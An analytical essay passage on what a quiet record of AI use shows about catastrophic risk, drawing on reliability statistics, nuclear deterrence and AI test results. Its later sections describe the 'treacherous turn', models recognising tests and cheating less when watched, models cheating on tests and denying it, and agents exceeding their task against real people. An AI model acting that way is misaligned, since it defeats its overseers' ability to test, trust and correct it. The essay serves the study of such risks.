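A large number of uses is excellent evidence about ordinary failures, such as false answers or faulty code, because these happen often enough to count. About 9,600 failures are enough to estimate their rate to within 2% at 95% confidence, and a service with billions of uses will soon collect that many examples of any common fault.

Rare failures take much longer to measure. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as American drivers. The last column assumes 100 cars that drive day and night at 25 miles per hour.

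| Type of failure | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |

A fleet that has matched human drivers on crashes has therefore covered less than 1% of the distance needed to show the same for deaths. The table also assumes that the cars never fail. If they kill people 20% less often than human drivers do, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, to have a good chance of showing the difference.

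A self-driving car could crash on any mile it travels, but some AI catastrophes may require an ability that earlier systems lacked, such as designing a new pathogen or keeping copies of itself running against its owners' wishes. If no model before this year could do these things, all earlier conversations would have passed without such a catastrophe, however dangerous the next model is. They would be no more evidence about that danger than the years before 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, are about the risk of a nuclear exchange.

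### If the risk doubles every year

A less extreme possibility is that earlier systems carried some risk, but much less than current ones. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe doubles every year, and call last year's risk one unit. The year before had half a unit and the year before that a quarter, so the total for all past years stays below two units, however far back the record goes. The coming year alone has two units, more than all the past years combined.

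To get an upper bound, let *r* be the present rate in catastrophes per year. The rate *t* years ago was *r* × 2^(−*t*), and adding this up over an endless past gives *r*/ln 2, or about 1.44*r*. The chance of a quiet past is then e^(−1.44*r*), which equals 5% when

*r* = 3 × ln 2 ≈ 2.1.

If the rate of AI catastrophes doubles every year, even an endless quiet run can't exclude, at 95% confidence, a present rate of about 2.1 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the coming year would be 95% if the doubling continued. Four quiet years already lower the bound to 2.2 a year, so more of them would barely change it. If the risk is constant, 81 quiet years lower the bound on the annual chance of a catastrophe to 3.6%, and every further quiet year lowers it more.

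Rates far below two catastrophes a year would still be worrying, and four quiet years provide little evidence about them. If the risk doubles every year and now stands at 0.2 catastrophes a year, the chance of four quiet years was 76%, and the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year is 25%. With a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of four quiet years would have been 99.6%, so the quiet record is only 1.3 times as likely in this much safer world.

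All of this assumes that the risk doubles even after allowing for safeguards. Better safeguards could slow the growth or reverse it. In the table, new capabilities alone would double the risk every year, and safeguards remove part of it.

| Share of risk that safeguards remove each year | Net change in risk each year | Upper bound after 4 quiet years | Upper bound after an endless quiet run |
|---|---|---|---|
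| None | Doubles | 2.2 a year | 2.1 a year |
| 40% | Rises by 20% | 1.1 a year | 0.5 a year |
| 50% | None | 0.7 a year | Zero |
| 75% | Halves | 0.14 a year | Zero |

If safeguards improved fast enough to halve the net risk every year, the bound of 0.14 would limit the total chance of a future catastrophe to about 18%. But four quiet years are compatible with every row of the table, so evidence that safeguards are improving this fast would have to come from testing them.

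### How fast capability is growing

The best-known measure of AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined a model's time horizon as how long humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely about software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

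The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

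Progress also looks slower outside tests of this kind. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times Google's. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

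Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't be enough to measure risk, because harm also depends on whether a system, or a person using it, tries to do something dangerous, what the system has access to, and whether anyone would notice in time to stop it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) treats risk assessment, capabilities and monitoring as separate areas of work. A model with ten times the time horizon of its predecessor could be no more dangerous if its developer gave it less access and watched it more closely. Risk can also rise without new capability, for example if a company puts an existing model in charge of a power grid.

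The doubling example would be right if every tenfold increase in time horizon doubled the risk, but nobody knows whether it does. If risk grew in proportion to time horizon, it would also grow tenfold a year, and the coming year would carry about nine times as much risk as all past years combined. If the risk came mainly from abilities that METR doesn't test, its figures might be a poor guide to the danger.

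Outsiders may not see the most important part of the record. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had until October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a reasonable motive. Still, if companies can keep this much of their progress confidential, they could also conceal a near miss with an unreleased model, as governments can conceal nuclear ones.

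### What engineers conclude from failure-free operation

Engineers have long had to decide how much to trust software that has never failed. A common target for critical systems on passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini showed that testing alone can't establish that software meets this target. For an observer who starts from ignorance, they use the same formula that gave 81/(81 + *t*) for nuclear non-use. Under that formula, the software must run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years on a single machine, before the observer can give it a 50% chance of running another billion without failure.

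Most of the confidence has to come from what people knew before the test. But *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that Bayesian methods need a complete prior, which is hard to supply in practice. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) asks for only one number, the initial probability that the system has no dangerous faults. It otherwise assumes the worst case, a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to cause a failure soon. The table shows how large the initial probability must be for 95% confidence that nothing will go wrong.

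| Future use as a multiple of past use | Initial probability of no dangerous faults |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

A modest prior belief that catastrophe is impossible is enough to be confident that a safe record will continue for a short time, which is why it makes sense to deploy a new system gradually. To be confident that it will continue for 100 times its current length, nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior. If AI risk doubles every year, the coming year holds as much risk as the whole past, so the row for a multiple of 1 applies. To be 95% confident of another quiet year, whether after four or 40, someone would need to have been 82% sure at the outset that AI could never cause a catastrophe.

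Growth in use has a similar effect even if the system never changes. With an initial probability of 92%, ten years without an accident justify 95% confidence in another 50 accident-free years if the fleet stays the same size. If the manufacturer has added vehicles at a steady rate and continues to do so, the 50 years fall to about 14. If total use doubles every year, they fall to 2.6, and a longer accident-free record doesn't raise that figure.

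Bishop and colleagues warn that their model doesn't hold after an upgrade unless the manufacturer can show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work on carrying evidence over from one version to the next, which requires similar conditions. An AI developer would struggle to meet such conditions, because a new AI model is usually built to do things the old one couldn't.

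The Ariane 5 rocket shows how an upgrade can make a good record misleading. Its engineers reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4, but those flights had never tested it on a rocket that picked up sideways speed as fast as Ariane 5. On the new rocket's first launch in 1996, the higher speed produced a number too large for the software to handle, and the rocket was lost within a minute.

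Safety arguments made before a system enters service can also be wrong, and the chance of that may matter more than the risk they calculate. In an example from Strigini (2025), the calculated risk is one in ten million per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is mistaken and the risk is really one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 1,000 per mission, almost all of it from the possible mistake. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where such assessments failed badly.

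A quiet run is strong evidence against a mistake of this kind. After 300 safe missions, the overall risk in Strigini's example would fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 18,000, because a system with a 1% risk would probably have failed by then. But the missions have to be alike. If each one were harder than the last, the run would provide little of that reassurance.

### Whether small failures teach enough

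Developers learn from small failures as well as from the absence of disaster. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because institutions adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A system has to prove reliable in less critical work before anyone lets it make important decisions. A system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe should therefore have failed somewhere less important first.

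Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this kind of learning stops working once AI is strong enough to overpower humanity. People can survive and correct the failures of weaker AI, but the first serious failure of an AI that strong couldn't be corrected. Safety methods would therefore have to work on the first try, on a system more powerful than any that developers could safely have tested. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

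How much a quiet run of AI could show depends largely on whether small failures and catastrophes have the same causes. American drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. If self-driving cars had the same ratio, their makers could estimate deaths by counting crashes. But a self-driving car might avoid nearly all minor collisions and still hit an unfamiliar obstacle at full speed, so a low crash rate wouldn't guarantee a low death rate. Nobody knows the ratio of small failures to catastrophes for AI, and it may change as models become more capable, or if they behave differently when tested.

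Experience with ordinary software gives each side some support. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the average time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time to 1,054, so the fixes worked. But this improvement of less than fourfold took an almost twelvefold increase in total running time. Common faults show up early and get fixed, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing failures as they appear makes a system much more reliable in everyday use, but it is a poor way to find faults that have not yet caused a failure.

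Faster progress also gives developers less time to learn from small failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires a time horizon 30 times as long as the first small, visible version of the same failure does. If horizons double every 3.6 months, developers would have about 18 months to notice, understand and fix the small failure. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that pace, developers would have at least two and a half years. The slower progress that Naam reports from inside OpenAI and Google would give them longer still.

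Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing for disasters that can happen only after institutions have handed over control, because institutions can watch for problems and stop. It is weaker for a system that could do great damage without anyone's permission. Four quiet years fit both views, and a fifth would too, since Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a catastrophe until systems are much more capable. Tracking particular small failures across generations of models, such as an agent exceeding its authority, would be more informative. If developers fixed such a failure and it stayed fixed in much more capable models, that would be evidence for the gradual view. If it kept returning in forms that were harder to detect, the lack of a catastrophe so far would offer little reassurance.

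## Whether the reasons for nuclear restraint have counterparts in AI

Hardly anyone who expects nuclear weapons to stay unused relies on the 81 years of non-use alone. That record barely distinguishes an annual risk of 0.1% from one of 1%, so people who are confident of the lower figure usually also have an explanation, such as governments' fear of retaliation, a shared taboo or careful control of the weapons. Four years without an AI catastrophe would be stronger evidence of low risk if someone could identify what had prevented one and show that it would still work on more capable systems.

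### Deterrence when nobody chooses the harm

Deterrence works on someone who is deciding whether to do harm. Fear of retaliation might stop a government from ordering AI agents to shut down another country's power grid, as long as the victim could tell who was responsible. But many of the AI disasters people worry about would be accidents, or would come from a system acting against its owners' wishes. Nobody would have decided to cause them, so a threat could at most make developers more careful.

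Restraint is also more expensive in AI, because a company that shelves a finished model gives up the income from it, while a leader usually gives up nothing by not launching a nuclear weapon. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked share prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

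Nuclear retaliation deters because the leader who orders a strike can expect to suffer for it. A company that releases an AI model might bear little of the harm it causes. Suppose that a release has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the catastrophe would do 10,000 times as much harm as the release earns. The expected harm is then ten times the gain, so the release is a bad risk for the world. But if the company bears only 1% of the harm, its expected loss is a tenth of its gain, and it still expects to profit. Liability law could make a company bear more of the harm, but no company can pay out more than it owns.

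### Threats against a rival's AI projects

The best-developed proposal for a counterpart to nuclear deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy*. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The threat is against building the system, so it applies whether the later harm would be deliberate or accidental. It also discourages such bids, because a state gains nothing from a project that its rivals will wreck.

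*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why states might behave this way. A government has reason to fear a rival's project because the AI could cause a disaster or give the rival a decisive advantage. Supporters of MAIM think that sabotage, or the threat of it, would cost much less and fail less often than alternatives such as massive spending on a race. If every relevant state is in this position and knows it, each should hold back. The paper considers mutual deterrence a promising strategy because it slows both sides down, while a race speeds up their work. But it warns that such threats could lead to military escalation.

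Schelling's reasoning about missiles suggests why that danger is serious. Weapons are stabilizing if they can survive an attack, but MAIM needs data centers to be vulnerable, because otherwise the threat of sabotage is empty. A government that expected a rival to move its data centers underground would have a reason to attack before the move.

States would also have to know how far their rivals had got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges. If 5% of a rival's large projects were truly dangerous, and spies flagged 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones, only about a third of the flagged projects would be dangerous. A government that sabotaged every flagged project would therefore hit mostly harmless ones, and the rival might well treat that as an unprovoked attack.

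Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They think no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so threats of sabotage are likely whatever anyone recommends. They argue that, with the right stabilizing measures, governments could make these threats a workable deterrent. This is a fair answer to people who call the proposal reckless, but it doesn't solve the problem of observation, which matters even more if governments will make such threats anyway.

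American policy in late 2026 looks more like a race. Lawder and Chiacu report that Treasury Secretary Bessent wants American labs to keep their lead because he sees it as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. In the same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Such restrictions may slow China, but they deter it only if they depend on what it does with AI. There is little public evidence that fear of sabotage has held back any major AI project, so MAIM is at best a plan for the future and can't explain the absence of an AI catastrophe so far.

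### Which line could carry a taboo

The nuclear taboo forbids one act, which is any use of nuclear weapons in war. Nine countries own the weapons without breaking it. If one were used, the whole world would probably hear within hours, and people remember from 1945 what that means. By contrast, people use AI all day for harmless purposes, so a norm for AI would have to forbid something much narrower than use.

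| Possible line | Could outsiders see a breach? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model above a set level of capability | Partly | Capability rises gradually and is hard to measure |
| Releasing a model without an outside audit | Yes, if auditors publish their results | A weak audit looks much like a strong one |
| Letting AI order a military attack | Rarely | An attack looks the same whoever chose the target |
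| Letting AI agents act against people who have not agreed to it | Often, because the victims may notice | It can happen by accident |

The 2026 commitment that comes closest to the second line is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. According to Basu, the accord is one page long and provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding".

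People would also call the nuclear taboo morally binding, but they mean that they would be horrified if someone broke it. A careless audit probably wouldn't provoke that reaction. The accord, as Basu describes it, is a promise by companies to police themselves, and a company that did this badly might break its promise without outsiders noticing. The accord also covers no Chinese developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", which seems right. If outside evaluators published their findings, companies would at least have to defend their conduct in public, much as treaties would make a government defend a nuclear strike.

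American and Chinese statements about human control come closer to the third line, but they are vaguer. At the White House on September 24, President Xi said AI should be "always under human control". Earlier that day, Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the official results of the visit. On AI, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about incidents, but the list does not mention human control. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, says the Chinese statement gives few details, though some experts still thought the steps important.

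The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent then announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but he described the agreement in two ways. He first told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Neither version specifies how much a person has to do, so an officer who approves 200 targets in an hour, with 18 seconds for each, would still count as involved.

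A norm might still grow out of these statements. The nuclear taboo also took years to form, but the bombings of 1945 had shown people what they were rejecting. AI has had no comparable event, and the longer it goes without one, the more a norm would have to depend on people imagining such an event rather than remembering one. Payne's simulated nuclear crises suggest that even a firm norm among people would not automatically restrain AI systems.

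### A system that might wait

Governments control nuclear weapons with locks, guards and rules about who may give orders. These measures can fail, but never because the weapon is trying to get past them. Inspectors also don't have to consider whether a warhead is behaving differently because it is being inspected, as they might with an AI system.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that a capable AI system whose goals conflict with its developers' might behave well only until it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. The developers would retrain it or shut it down if it misbehaved while weak, so a system that understood this would do better by cooperating at first. Bostrom called the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". A system that shared its developers' goals would cooperate too, so good behavior while a system is weak is equally likely whether or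 not it shares those goals. In that case, a record without incidents does not change the odds that we live in a safe world rather than an unsafe one.

The result resembles the anthropic shadow, but Thomas's reply, that survival is evidence of low risk, doesn't help here. Before a treacherous turn would happen, everyone is alive whether or not the AI is treacherous, so survival isn't evidence either way.

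Bostrom's conclusion depends on how well the system conceals itself. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe, meaning it never misbehaves, or unsafe. An unsafe model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real, but never in a test it detects. The table shows what we could conclude from 50 tests without misbehavior.

| Share of tests the unsafe model recognizes | Chance that it passes all 50 | Odds in favor of the safe model |
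|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 194 to 1 |
| 50% | 8% | 13 to 1 |
| 90% | 61% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 99% | 95% | 1.05 to 1 |
| All | 100% | even |

The record of 50 tests is still good evidence if the model recognizes half of them as tests, but it is almost no evidence if the model recognizes 99% of them. The testers may not know what share it recognizes.

### What models do when they recognize a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from those tests that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. It also states that alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, "is not solved". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026) writes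 that, according to the institute's report, models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

More models are also learning to recognize tests. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models almost never recognized tests at first, but within a few months did so nearly as often as American models. One DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

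Recognizing a test is harmless unless it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) checked whether it does, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

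A change of that size could badly mislead a tester. The chance of seeing ten honest runs in a row is 1.6% at a cheating rate of 34%, but 48% at a rate of 7%. The evidence is thin, though. The work took a couple of days, and the comparison used a single task and a line that peralice chose because it had looked the most revealing in earlier tests. Peralice calls the results very tentative.

Evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did better in real use, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only for the testers. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially improved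 its results, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. Some poor test results may therefore come from models misunderstanding what the test is about.

Models also still fail tests openly. When AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). This dishonesty is a good reason not to rely on what a model reports about itself. But a model that was hiding its faults until it grew stronger would be unlikely to cheat in front of a government tester. As long as models fail openly, developers can learn from the failures. If the failures suddenly stopped, it could mean either that developers had fixed the problem or that models had become better at spotting tests.

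None of this refutes Bostrom. A system waiting to become stronger would behave well with both customers and testers, so Hsu and Arnesen's result counts only against the simpler worry that models behave for inspectors and misbehave for everyone else. No amount of good behavior could refute Bostrom's argument, which is a reason not to be too confident in it. It requires training to produce a system that has lasting goals of its own, understands its position well enough to hide them, and almost never slips. Researchers can investigate each premise, and if such a system would sometimes slip, a clean record is some evidence that a model is not hiding such goals.

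### Observations that would justify growing confidence

A long period of stable capability would help most directly, because if the same models stayed in use for years, each quiet year would repeat roughly the same trial. If the risk doubles every year, more quiet years barely lower the upper bound on it. Stability would also weaken Bostrom's argument, because a system waiting to become more capable would not become so, though it could still gain power if people gave it more access. But evidence from stability alone builds up slowly. At a constant risk, it takes 29 quiet years to bring the 95% upper bound below 10% a year.

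Nobody expects the whole field to stop changing for 29 years, but a company or government can keep one version of a system in one job, such as scheduling trains, and count its hours of operation. That record would be good evidence about that system in that job, though it would provide little evidence about next year's model.

An open record of near misses would add evidence faster. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By October it could resume most of its testing. The public learned of the incident within months, while historians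 still argue about what happened aboard the submarine B-59 in 1962.

Developers have been less willing to disclose other incidents. According to Basu, a newspaper revealed in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. When disclosure is this uneven, a count of incidents is hard to interpret. Ten reported near misses could mean 50 real ones if developers report one in five, or about 12 if they report four in five. A rising count might even be good news if it meant developers were hiding less. Measuring a trend would require developers to report every incident of a defined kind and the number of runs in which it could have happened. The new channel between the United States and China could eventually extend such a record to both countries, but only if they use it to report incidents that embarrass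 them.

The most valuable evidence would be a tested explanation of why nothing has happened. Such explanations are easier to test for AI than for nuclear weapons, because researchers can copy a model, change one thing and run it thousands of times, while nobody can rerun the Cold War without the hotline or the taboo. Hsu and Arnesen did this on a small scale. They suspected that models' beliefs about the purpose of a test were affecting the results, and when they changed those beliefs, the results changed too.

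The same method could test whether developers would notice a system that was waiting. Researchers could train a hidden goal into some models and ask auditors, who don't know which models have one, to find it. Suppose the auditors catch 90% of the hidden goals and wrongly accuse 10% of the ordinary models. A clean audit would then be nine times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. Passing 50 tests would be less than twice as likely for a safe model if an unsafe one recognized 90% of the tests. Goals that arise on their own in training may be harder to find than planted ones, and because monitoring is getting harder, an audit that works on one generation of models may not work on the next. The auditors would have to repeat the exercise with new hidden goals for each more capable model.
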